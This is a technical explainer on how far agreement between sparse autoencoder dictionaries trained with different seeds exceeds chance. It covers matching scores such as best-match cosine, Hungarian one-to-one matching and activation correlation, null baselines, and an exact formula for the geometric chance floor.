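# Chance baselines for agreement between independently trained sparse dictionaries

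## What agreement between two dictionaries is meant to prove

Each layer of a neural network outputs a list of numbers called an activation vector. In a large language model, the vector has thousands of entries, and every layer computes a new one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, want to know what these vectors encode. Single entries, or neurons, are poor units for this because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

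A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space. This works as long as few of the properties are present at once. An activation vector would then be roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Such a list is called a dictionary. Its directions have unit length, and sparse combinations of them (combinations that use only a few) approximate the data.

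The directions in a dictionary aren't known beforehand, so an algorithm has to learn them from a large sample of activations, starting from random numbers. Two runs with different random numbers often produce dictionaries that partly overlap. Interpretability researchers cite this overlap as evidence that the shared directions correspond to something real. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the dictionaries would overlap if there were nothing real to find.

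### The sparse autoencoder

The usual dictionary learner in this field is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one hidden layer whose training target is its own input. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries, the version of Bricken and colleagues computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The first equation, the encoder, computes $m$ numbers, one per hidden unit, and the ReLU function replaces the negative ones with zero. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each number by its own direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds up the results. The two $b$ terms are learned offsets. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary, and a hidden unit with its encoder row and decoder column is a latent. "Feature" is best kept for the property that a latent may represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same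 Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) also makes this distinction. Usually $m$ is much larger than $d$. For example, Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise, on average over the data,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, and penalising it drives most of them to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest hidden values and sets the others to zero.

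The order of the latents doesn't matter in either version. Shuffling the rows of a trained SAE's encoder (with their offsets) and the columns of its decoder in the same way leaves $\hat{x}$ and the loss unchanged, because the decoder adds up the same terms in a different order. A dictionary of $m$ latents thus has $m!$ equivalent orderings, and latent 12 of one run has no reason to correspond to latent 12 of another. In a ReLU network one could also double a latent's encoder weights and halve its decoder vector without changing the output, but the standard recipe prevents this by holding decoder vectors at unit length. Any comparison of two dictionaries therefore begins with a matching, which pairs latents by some measure of similarity. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two decoder vectors, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular.

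### The inference and the figure it rests on

Agreement between runs is attractive as evidence because so little else is available. On a real network nobody knows the true directions, and good reconstruction is a weak substitute. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some directions occurred far more often than others, as in real data, every kind explained about 71% of the variance, and three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the directions. An SAE can evidently reconstruct well with mostly the wrong dictionary. Repeating the training with another seed (the number that fixes the random choices of a run, above all the starting weights) needs no known answer. The argument then runs as follows:

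1. Two SAEs train on the same activations, with the same settings and different seeds.
2. After matching, many latents of one have a nearly parallel counterpart in the other.
3. The random choices were independent, so they cannot have produced the agreement.
4. The agreement must therefore come from the data, which both runs had in common.
5. What the data contributed is a set of features, and the matched latents represent them.

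Bricken and colleagues give a careful version of it. They write that recurrence could be significant evidence that features are "'real', or at least reproducible", and they allow that the features might still come from the learning method, provided it produces them consistently. (They compared dictionaries from two separately trained transformers, which is a harder test than two SAE seeds on one network.)

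The best-known figure has been used to argue the opposite. Paulo and Belrose trained an SAE with 131,000 latents on a feedforward layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, and found that only 30% of the features recurred under a second seed. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. The 30% is low compared with the 100% expected if there were a single correct dictionary and every run found it. But it might be very high compared with the share that would pass the same matching rule if the data contained no features, which the paper doesn't report.

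Lower scores are also hard to interpret without a chance baseline. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, treats a mean matched cosine of about 0.35 as a sign that different seeds reach different, equally valid decompositions. A thousand random directions would give best matches of around 0.3 in a layer with 100 dimensions, but below 0.1 in a layer with 4,000. So 0.35 may be close to chance or well above it, depending on the width of the layer.

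Low agreement does not show that the features are wrong, either. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with only 80 true directions. The learned dictionaries had a mean similarity of 0.95 to the true directions but only 0.77 to each other. When an SAE has more latents than there are true directions, several latents can match the same direction about equally well, and different runs settle on different ones.

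### Four ways for two runs to agree

The last three steps of the numbered argument are its weakest, because independent random choices produce some agreement, the runs share a training method as well as data, and the data contribute other things besides features.

The first possible explanation for agreement is chance. A space of fixed dimension has limited room, so if each dictionary holds tens of thousands of directions, every direction in one will have a neighbour in the other that is closer to it than a typical direction is. This effect grows with the number of latents and shrinks as the dimension increases.

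The covariance of the data, which describes how strongly the activations vary in each direction and which entries vary together, is another source of overlap. Activations vary much more along some directions than along others, and because the loss squares the errors, errors along the high-variance directions add the most to it. Training therefore has to place decoder vectors along those directions, and would do so even if the data were Gaussian with no sparse features. Two sets of vectors concentrated in the same part of the space lie closer together than two sets spread over all of it.

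*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) shows that runs can share a region without sharing directions. The study trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations and identified the latents that almost never reappeared from one run to the next. Together, these latents spanned much the same lower-dimensional subspace in every run. The subspace was therefore a reproducible property of the activations, even though the choice of directions within it depended on the seed.

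The runs may also share a starting point, most obviously when they use the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, and they suspect that this contributed to an earlier success in matching latents between adjacent layers. A shared start matters because training may not move the vectors far from it. Korznikov and colleagues observed that the loss levels off early, while decoder vectors are still near their initial values. Using different seeds removes the identical start, but some common influences can remain. For instance, the recipe of Bricken and colleagues restarts latents that have stopped firing and points them at data vectors that the SAE reconstructs badly. Two runs that fail on the same unusual inputs could therefore pick up the same replacements.

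The remaining explanation, and the one everyone hopes for, is that the data contain sparse structure and both runs found it. Theory gives good support for this hope. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem of Hillar and Sommer (2015) about data in which every point is a combination of at most $k$ dictionary directions. Suppose that in each of two dictionaries, no two different combinations of at most $k$ directions give the same vector (the "spark condition"), and that both dictionaries reproduce a sufficiently rich set of such points exactly. Then the two dictionaries are identical up to the order and scale of their directions. The rich set that the theorem supplies has $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ points, which is 940,800 for a toy dictionary of 16 directions used three at a time. This requirement looks far stricter than necessary, since Song and colleagues used 50,000 points in a toy experiment of that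 size and TopK SAEs still matched the true dictionary with a mean similarity of 0.97.

SAEs do not reconstruct real activations exactly, and Song and colleagues concede that nobody can verify from a finite sample whether the data contain the required set. Even with better data, the argument from seeds would have a logical gap. The theorem proves that sparse structure leads to agreement, but the argument from seeds runs in the other direction, from agreement to sparse structure, and that step is safe only once other explanations for the agreement have been ruled out.

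### Null baselines, in order

A null baseline is the agreement one would expect if the structure one wants to prove were absent. Korznikov and colleagues applied the same logic to the scores researchers usually use to judge SAEs. They froze parts of an SAE at random values, or held its directions close to their random start, and trained the rest. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, on a test of how well a language model can explain the latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of causal editing. A score that a largely random dictionary can almost match is poor evidence of learned features. Their baselines don't cover agreement between seeds, which needs its own series of nulls, each ruling out one more way that dictionaries could agree without the structure in question.

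| Null baseline | Explanation it removes | Claim that survives if the observed agreement is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniformly random directions (the geometric floor) | Large sets of directions overlap by chance | Something common to both runs shaped the dictionaries |
| Random directions drawn with the covariance of the data | Both dictionaries lean towards the dominant directions | The runs agree on more than where the variance lies |
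| Dictionaries trained by the full procedure on surrogate data (the fitted null) | The training procedure pulls the runs together | The real data hold structure that the surrogate lacks, and both runs found it |
| Dictionaries trained on a network with random weights | Structure in the input text survives passage through any network | The network's own training contributed to the structure |

Surrogate data are artificial data that keep chosen statistics of the real data and destroy the rest. What the fitted null can prove depends on which statistics are kept. For example, Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations contain no sparse features. If dictionaries trained on the real activations agree clearly more than dictionaries trained on the Gaussian data, the excess comes from something beyond covariance. That could be sparse features, but it could also be clusters or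 a few extreme tokens. The surrogate runs must also share with each other whatever the real runs shared, including starting weights and data order. Otherwise, the comparison doesn't control for agreement caused by those shared conditions.

The random network helps test whether agreement reflects what the network has learned, since an SAE's latents may instead capture regularities in the text. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix of their transformer and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of its latents each fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others, although automated scoring gave this dictionary a higher median than the one trained on the real transformer. Heap and colleagues, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), likewise found that SAEs on random transformers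 yield plausible automatic explanations. Common tokens are real structure in the text, and two seeds could well agree on them, but that agreement would not be evidence of anything the network has learned.

### Three things that "real feature" can mean

In its weakest sense, a real feature is a reproducible result of the method. Agreement well above the geometric floor is enough to show this, whatever the cause, and it is useful because another team can retrain the SAE and get the same latent. It does not by itself show that the latent reflects something about the model. In a replication published alongside *Towards Monosemanticity*, Neel Nanda reported that more than half of his SAE's latents almost never fired and had nearly the same encoder vector. The same direction turned up under other seeds, which suggested to him that it was "a true thing about the model". Bricken and colleagues had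 seen a similar group of latents and thought it an artifact of training. Nanda's follow-up supports their view, because when he forced the SAE away from the shared direction, another such cluster formed around a new one. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series, adds that these latents took up most of the capacity of very wide SAEs.

A stronger claim is that the feature is a structure in the activations, which other methods could also find. The fitted null tests this claim.

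The strongest claim is that the network uses the feature as a unit in its own computation. Lewis Smith uses this sense in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, where he defines a feature as a linear direction with a specific function in the model. No null baseline for agreement can test this claim. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that studying activations in isolation is likely to find features that help explain the activations' statistics, rather than the features the model's computations rely on. Dictionaries trained from different seeds could agree perfectly on features that only describe the activations. Song and colleagues, who want consistency reported as a standard metric for SAEs, warn that highly consistent dictionaries can still support unfaithful explanations.

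Evidence that the network uses a latent has to come from intervention. In an ablation, the experimenter subtracts one latent's contribution from the activation, runs the rest of the network and records how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues did this with a latent that fires on Arabic script, and the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. The SAE's training did not involve the later layers, so the effect is independent evidence about the network.

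Latents that recur across training runs tend to be ones the network uses. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from their GPT-2 SAEs and replaced the original activation with the resulting reconstruction. Removing latents that recur in nearly every run hurt next-token prediction much more than removing four times as many that almost never recur, a ratio they chose because the unstable latents fire less often. This result is an average over large groups, so it doesn't show that the network uses any particular recurring latent. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends counting matched pairs with a high decoder cosine separately from pairs that pass a test on the network's output. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share that passes the output test rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

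## Choosing an agreement score

The same dictionaries can look fairly similar or almost unrelated, depending on the score. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs with three seeds on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In one configuration, the mean best-match cosine was 0.48 and 48% of the latents had a match above 0.7, but only 1.7% counted as shared under a stricter rule. Each score has its own chance level, so comparing an observed agreement with a null baseline requires knowing which score was used.

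### Scores that compare directions

Let dictionary $A$ have the directions $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and dictionary $B$ the directions $b_1,\dots,b_n$. All of them have unit length, so the cosine between $a_i$ and $b_j$ is the dot product $s_{ij}=a_i\cdot b_j$. The simplest score finds the most similar latent of $B$ for each latent of $A$ and averages the cosines:

$$S_{\text{best}}(A\to B)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\, s_{ij}.$$

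*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) uses these maxima to compare SAEs from different seeds. They take little compute, but several latents of $A$ can have the same best match, and a latent of $B$ that resembles nothing in $A$ doesn't lower the score. The result can therefore change when $A$ and $B$ are swapped, so Jedryszek and Crook average the two directions.

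A one-to-one matching uses every latent exactly once. For dictionaries of equal size the score is

$$S_{\text{1:1}}(A,B)=\frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_{i\,\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $m!$ ways of pairing the latents. Nobody can try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing in a time that grows with $m^3$. It keeps one number for every latent in either dictionary, and for every possible pair the two numbers must add up to at least the pair's cosine. The sum of all the numbers is then a ceiling on the total of any pairing. The algorithm lowers this ceiling until it can form a complete pairing in which each pair's numbers add up exactly to its cosine. That pairing reaches the ceiling, so no other pairing has a higher total.

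Song and colleagues took a few hours to match two dictionaries of 65,536 latents on a multi-core processor. Their score, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), is the one-to-one mean with $|s_{ij}|$ instead of $s_{ij}$. Despite its name, it doesn't use correlations between activations.

An average can hide very different situations. A mean of 0.6 could come from pairs that all have a cosine of 0.6, or from 60% identical pairs and 40% perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose found a distribution with two humps, one of close matches and one of poor ones, and therefore counted latents instead. If $c_i$ is the cosine between latent $i$ and its match under either rule, the shared fraction is

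$$F_\theta=\frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,i : c_i\ge\theta\,\},$$

usually with $\theta=0.7$. Their own definition is stricter. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, and a latent counts as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. In a pair of SAEs with 32,768 latents, the average cosine was 0.72 where the two matchings agreed and 0.33 where they didn't.

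With many seeds, one can also score each latent separately. Gerasimov and colleagues took one SAE as a reference and, for each of its latents, computed the share of the other 95 runs in which the best-match cosine reached 0.7. They call a latent stable if this share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

### A worked example

Take two dictionaries with three latents each:

$$a_1=(1,0,0),\quad a_2=(0.6,0.8,0),\quad a_3=(0,0,1),$$
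$$b_1=(0.8,0.6,0),\quad b_2=(0,0,1),\quad b_3=(0,-1,0).$$

Their cosines are:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.96 | 0 | −0.80 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ have $b_1$ as their best match. From $A$ to $B$, the mean best-match cosine is $(0.80+0.96+1)/3=0.92$, and all three latents pass the 0.7 threshold. In the other direction, the best-match cosine for $b_3$ is 0, so the mean drops to 0.65.

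A one-to-one matching can use $b_1$ only once. The highest total cosine is 1.96, from pairing $a_2$ with $b_1$, $a_3$ with $b_2$, and $a_1$ with $b_3$. (No matching can exceed this, because if we assign 0, 0.16, 0 to the elements of $A$ and 0.8, 1, 0 to those of $B$, each pair's numbers add up to at least its cosine, and all six add up to 1.96.) So $a_1$ no longer counts as shared, although it has a neighbour at cosine 0.80.

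Taking absolute values changes the pairing. The best total is now 2.60, with $a_1$ paired with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_3$, even though the angle between $a_2$ and $b_3$ is 143 degrees.

The strict rule also uses encoder vectors. Suppose each encoder vector equals its decoder vector, except for $b_2$, whose encoder vector is $(-0.8,0,0.6)$. The signed encoder matching gives the same pairs as before, but the encoder cosine of $a_3$ and $b_2$ is only 0.6, so the pair fails the rule.

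| Score | Mean cosine | Latents that pass at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best match, $A$ to $B$ | 0.92 | 3 of 3 |
| Best match, $B$ to $A$ | 0.65 | 2 of 3 |
| One-to-one, signed cosines | 0.65 | 2 of 3 |
| One-to-one, absolute cosines | 0.87 | 3 of 3 |
| Encoder and decoder matchings agree | – | 1 of 3 |

Trained dictionaries contain such cases too. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared a ReLU SAE with a dictionary from their own training method on CLIP, a vision model. Five latents of the second dictionary had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with the same "beer bottle" latent of the SAE. These five latents responded to narrower things, such as bottle necks and bubbles. The best-match rule counts all five as matched, while a one-to-one matching can count only one.

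### Scores that compare activations

Two latents with parallel decoder vectors contribute the same direction to a reconstruction, but they may fire on different inputs, because the encoder determines when a latent fires. To compare the firing itself, one runs both SAEs on the same inputs $t=1,\dots,T$ and computes the Pearson correlation between the activations $z_{ti}$ of one latent and $z'_{tj}$ of the other:

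$$r_{ij}=\frac{\sum_t (z_{ti}-\bar z_i)(z'_{tj}-\bar z'_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (z_{ti}-\bar z_i)^2\,\sum_t (z'_{tj}-\bar z'_j)^2}}.$$

Choi and colleagues match the latents by decoder cosine, then average $r$ over the matched pairs. They call the result MCC, which is easily confused with PW-MCC.

A cruder score ignores the strength of the activations. If $F_i$ is the set of inputs on which latent $i$ fires, and $F'_j$ the same for latent $j$ of the other dictionary, the Jaccard overlap is

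$$J_{ij}=\frac{|F_i\cap F'_j|}{|F_i\cup F'_j|}.$$

Two latents that each fire on 100 tokens and have 60 of them in common score $60/140=0.43$. If one fires on 100 tokens and the other on the same 100 plus 900 more, the score is only 0.1, so a difference in how often latents fire lowers it sharply. Different latents can also have moderate scores. The five beer-related latents, all from one dictionary, respond to different things, but their pairwise overlaps were between 0.36 and 0.57.

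Activation scores depend on the encoder as well as the dictionary. In one experiment on artificial data with 3,072 known directions, Choi and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE whose decoder vectors had a mean cosine of 0.98 with the true directions, but whose activations had a correlation of 0.83 with the true coefficients. When they kept the decoder fixed and replaced the encoder with an optimisation for each input, the correlation rose to 0.975. Two SAEs can therefore have nearly the same dictionary and still get a mediocre activation score.

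Correlations are hard to estimate for rare latents. A latent that fires on one token in a million fires only about 20 times in a sample of 20 million tokens, and if a latent never fires in the sample, its correlation is undefined.

### Where the 0.7 comes from

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is not very close. Two perpendicular directions can both match a third at this threshold, because the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.707 with each.

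In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) had earlier used the threshold to compare SAEs of different sizes. They inserted single latents from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents into one with 768 and recorded the change in reconstruction error. Latents with a best-match cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, so they added something the smaller SAE lacked. More similar latents tended to increase it, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, however, they set the threshold at 0.4. They chose both values by exploratory analysis, which is reasonable for sorting latents but gives no reason to expect that 0.7 suits every model.

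Gerasimov and colleagues took their matching rule from this work. Paulo and Belrose present the 0.7 threshold as a choice and plot the shared fraction at other thresholds. There is some evidence that 0.7 is in a sensible range. Song and colleagues had a language model describe matched latents and rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. But these ratings don't measure how often latents would reach such cosines by chance.

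It's safer to report the stable fraction across the full range of thresholds. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the threshold for several types of SAE, the stable fraction fell steadily, but the ranking of the types stayed the same.

### What moves a score when the features stay the same

**Width.** Adding latents to $B$, even random ones, can raise a best-match cosine but never lower it, because the maximum is then taken over a longer list. If $A$ also grows, its new latents enter the average, so the score can rise or fall.

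**Dead latents.** Some latents stop firing during training, and their decoder vectors may then stop changing. Including these latents in the average is optional, and researchers define them differently. Braun and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't fired in 500,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues use a firing rate below one in a million, and Jedryszek and Crook keep only latents whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.1.

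This filter can change the result considerably. In one of Jedryszek and Crook's MNIST configurations, the strict rule counted 12.5% of all latents as shared, and 22.5% of those that passed the filter. In another, filtering lowered the figure from 4.9% to 2.9%. They also trained SAEs on a small language model, where a penalty on large weights raised the shared fraction among surviving latents from under 2% to about 35%. But in the case where they give counts, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive, so the number of shared latents rose much less, from fewer than 330 to roughly 600.

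**Duplicates.** If both runs find the same direction and each represents it with ten nearly identical latents, one reproducible direction counts ten times. If only run $A$ has the copies, the best-match score from $A$ to $B$ still counts all ten, whereas a one-to-one matching has to pair nine of them with other latents in $B$. Choi and colleagues found that duplicates inflated the score of their own method. Without a term that discourages duplicates, it reached a mean matched cosine of 0.85 on CLIP, with about 5,600 duplicated latents out of 12,288. With the term, the score was 0.78 and almost no duplicates remained.

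**Unequal sizes.** Leask and colleagues compared a 1,536-latent SAE with a 768-latent one and report that 657 of the larger SAE's latents had a low best-match cosine. The other 879 outnumber the smaller SAE's latents, so some of them must share a best match. A one-to-one matching could have paired at most 768 of the larger SAE's latents.

PW-MCC averages over as many pairs as the smaller dictionary has latents and ignores the remaining latents in the larger one. Song and colleagues' 160-latent SAEs scored higher against the 80 true directions than against each other. The score against the true directions covers only the best 80 pairs and leaves out half of the SAE's latents, while the score between runs covers all 160. Part of the gap may therefore come from this difference in coverage.

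**Signs.** Activations in a ReLU SAE are never negative, so latents with opposite decoder vectors push the reconstruction in opposite directions, and signed cosines are the natural choice. Absolute cosines make sense for SAEs that allow negative activations. Song and colleagues use them throughout because the uniqueness theorem behind their score treats a direction and its negative as equivalent. Absolute cosines raise the chance level, since a latent can match either $b_j$ or $-b_j$. Papers aren't always clear about which they use. Choi and colleagues define their decoder score with signed cosines but elsewhere say the matching uses absolute cosines. The choice matters for a null, even though it hardly affects a pair with a cosine of 0.95.

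### How much the choice matters in practice

On trained dictionaries, the choice between best match and one-to-one matching usually makes little difference to which latents count as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues computed both and found that the intersection of the two sets of matched latents, divided by their union, was 0.978. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that the shared fraction barely changed. For most latents, the one-to-one partner assigned by the Hungarian algorithm was also the best match. The exceptions were latents whose best match was paired with another latent.

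This doesn't carry over to random dictionaries. If $A$ and $B$ each consist of $m$ independent random directions, each latent of $A$ has an essentially arbitrary best match in $B$. The expected share of $B$ that is not the best match of any latent in $A$ is then at least $(1-1/m)^m$, or about 37% for large $m$. In a one-to-one matching, at least as large a share of $A$ must therefore be paired with something other than its best match. So the two rules can agree almost perfectly on the observed dictionaries and still have different null baselines.

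Decoder cosine and activation similarity are also correlated for good matches. Leask and colleagues found a coefficient of determination of 0.87 between the two across their GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, using only pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5. They preferred decoder cosine because it takes less compute and reflects a latent's effect on the reconstruction. Their result excludes weaker matches, where most chance matches would fall in a wide layer.

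Choi and colleagues provide the most direct test of matching by geometry against matching by activation. They trained seven kinds of dictionary on CLIP with three seeds each, and matched the latents twice, first by decoder vector and then by mean activation on each of 50,000 images. Mean decoder cosines were somewhat lower under the second matching (0.53 instead of 0.56 for TopK SAEs, for example), as expected, since it does not maximise that score. The only change in the ranking of the seven methods by decoder cosine was that second and third place swapped (0.694 and 0.683 under the first matching, 0.644 and 0.658 under the second), although the paper claims that the ranking stayed identical.

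The score averaged over the matched pairs mattered far more than the method used to match them. MP-SAE, a variant that selects latents one at a time based on what is still unexplained, came second of seven on decoder cosine under the first matching and third under the second, but sixth on activation correlation under both. Calling one method "more consistent" than another is therefore incomplete without naming the score. The strict rule can make an even larger difference, as the drop from 48% to 1.7% on MNIST shows, although that comparison changes both the matching rule and the encoder requirement.

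A null must therefore use the same score, filters and matching as the observation. That includes the threshold, the treatment of signs, the direction of comparison if the score has one, and the sample of inputs if it uses activations. Gerasimov and colleagues did this in their control experiment by training SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 with the same recipe and scoring them with the same rule at every threshold. If a researcher removes dead latents and duplicates from the real SAEs, they must apply the same criteria to the null SAEs, even if this removes far more or far fewer latents.

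## How much random directions agree

The geometric floor is the agreement between dictionaries of independent and uniformly random directions. Calculating it requires no data or training. An exact formula gives the floor for best-match cosines with $m$ candidates in $d$ dimensions, so a reader can calculate it for a published result in seconds.

### One pair of random directions

Rotating two random unit vectors $u$ and $v$ together doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate the space until $u$ points along the first axis. The cosine $s=u\cdot v$ is then the first coordinate of $v$.

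One way to draw $v$ is to take $d$ independent values $g_1,\dots,g_d$ from a normal distribution and divide them by the length of the resulting vector. This gives

$$s^2=\frac{g_1^2}{g_1^2+g_2^2+\dots+g_d^2}.$$

The numerator is one squared normal variable, and the denominator adds $d-1$ more of the same kind. A ratio of this form follows the Beta distribution with parameters $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac{d-1}{2}$. Its mean is $1/d$, so a typical cosine has a size of about $1/\sqrt d$: 0.088 in 128 dimensions, 0.036 in 768 and 0.016 in 4,096. Positive and negative values are equally likely, and the density of $s$ is

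$$f_d(s)=\frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac{d-1}{2}\big)}\,(1-s^2)^{(d-3)/2}.$$

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the same law in terms of the angle $\theta$ between the vectors. The density of $\theta$ is proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{d-2}$, so it peaks at 90 degrees and narrows as $d$ grows. After rescaling, the density looks very close to a normal curve from about five dimensions upward.

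This is the precise form of the saying that random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The saying applies to typical pairs, but a matching algorithm selects the most similar pair it can find.

### The best of many candidates

Let $F_d(s)$ be the probability that a single random cosine is at most $s$. For $s\ge 0$,

$$F_d(s)=\tfrac12\Big[1+I_{s^2}\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac{d-1}{2}\big)\Big],$$

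where $I$ is the distribution function of the Beta law, which any statistics library can compute. For one latent of $A$, the cosines with the $m$ random directions of $B$ are independent. The largest is at most $s$ only if all of them are, so

$$P\big(\max_j s_{ij}\le s\big)=F_d(s)^m.$$

The median best match is the value of $s$ at which this probability is one half. For large $m$, a single random cosine exceeds this value with probability $\ln 2/m$, or about $0.693/m$.

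With 1,024 candidates in 128 dimensions, this probability is one in 1,477. In a normal distribution, one value in 1,477 lies more than 3.20 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation is 0.088, so the normal approximation puts the median at 0.283. The exact median is 0.279, because the Beta distribution has slightly thinner tails.

The values below are our own calculations from the exact formula. The first two rows use the sizes of synthetic experiments discussed later in this section, and the last column gives a common approximation.

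| Dimensions $d$ | Candidates $m$ | Median best signed cosine | Median best absolute cosine | $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 0.604 | 0.683 | 0.833 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.662 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 0.279 | 0.295 | 0.329 |
| 768 | 32,768 | 0.147 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.076 |

The probability that a cosine exceeds $s$ falls roughly like $e^{-ds^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $1/m$ and solving for $s$ gives the approximation $\sqrt{2\ln m/d}$. The formula makes it easy to see that the dimension matters much more than the number of latents, but its values are too high, by 18% in the 128-dimensional row and 10% in the last row. Using it as the baseline would therefore underestimate how far real agreement exceeds chance.

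The error arises because the approximation ignores the factor in front of the exponential. Including that factor gives

$$d\,s^2\approx 2\ln m-\ln\ln m-1.80,$$

which yields 0.281, 0.147 and 0.069 for the last three rows. Cai and colleagues prove a result with the same kind of correction. They study the smallest angle among all pairs of $n$ random vectors, so their leading term is $4\ln n$ instead of $2\ln m$, and they also subtract $\ln\ln n$.

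Adding directions to a dictionary raises the chance baseline very slowly. In 768 dimensions, the median best match reaches 0.2 only with about 60 million random directions. Making the layer four times as wide roughly halves the baseline.

The best matches also vary little from one random latent to the next. With 32,768 candidates in 768 dimensions, 90% of the best matches fall between 0.135 and 0.167. The average over a whole dictionary varies far less, so a single calculation is enough.

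### Checks against simulation and trained dictionaries

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu uses the same kind of argument to derive a null for the mean best-match cosine, and reports predictions within 0.03% of simulated baselines for dimensions from 128 to 1,024. The mean is slightly higher than the median in wide layers because a few latents match unusually well by chance.

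The formula also describes some of the matches between trained SAEs. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* compares dictionaries of different sizes, trained from different starting weights on a 128-neuron layer of a small language model. The cosines between each latent of a 1,024-latent dictionary and its best match among 8,192 latents formed two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.3. For 8,192 random candidates, the formula gives a median of 0.325.

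The post then compares the lower peak with simulations. Below a cosine of 0.5, the histogram of the trained dictionaries looked almost identical to one from random dictionaries of the same sizes. The post measures the difference with the earth mover's distance, which is the least amount of shifting needed to turn one histogram into the other. The trained histogram was much closer to the random histograms of the same sizes than to one with twice as many candidates (16,384). According to the formula, this doubling moves the median by only 0.014, so the comparison was quite sensitive.

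A latent in the lower peak has no counterpart in the other dictionary. The post lists three possible explanations: the latent is dead, it fits noise, or it represents something real that the other dictionary does not capture.

Latents without a counterpart still score about 0.33 in this layer, so a mean best-match cosine of 0.5 could mean that only a quarter of the latents have a perfect match.

### Absolute cosines and one-to-one matching

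Taking absolute values has almost exactly the same effect as doubling $m$. The median best absolute cosine among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions is 0.147, the same as the median best signed cosine among 32,768. Taking absolute values raises the chance baseline by only a few thousandths in a wide layer, but by about 0.08 in eight dimensions.

One-to-one matching lowers the chance baseline because two latents can no longer share the same neighbour. This lower baseline has no equally simple formula, but the mean best-match cosine is an upper limit, since no pairing can give a latent a partner closer than its best match. A greedy pairing, which repeatedly matches the remaining pair with the highest cosine, gives a lower limit, since the best pairing's total must be at least as high.

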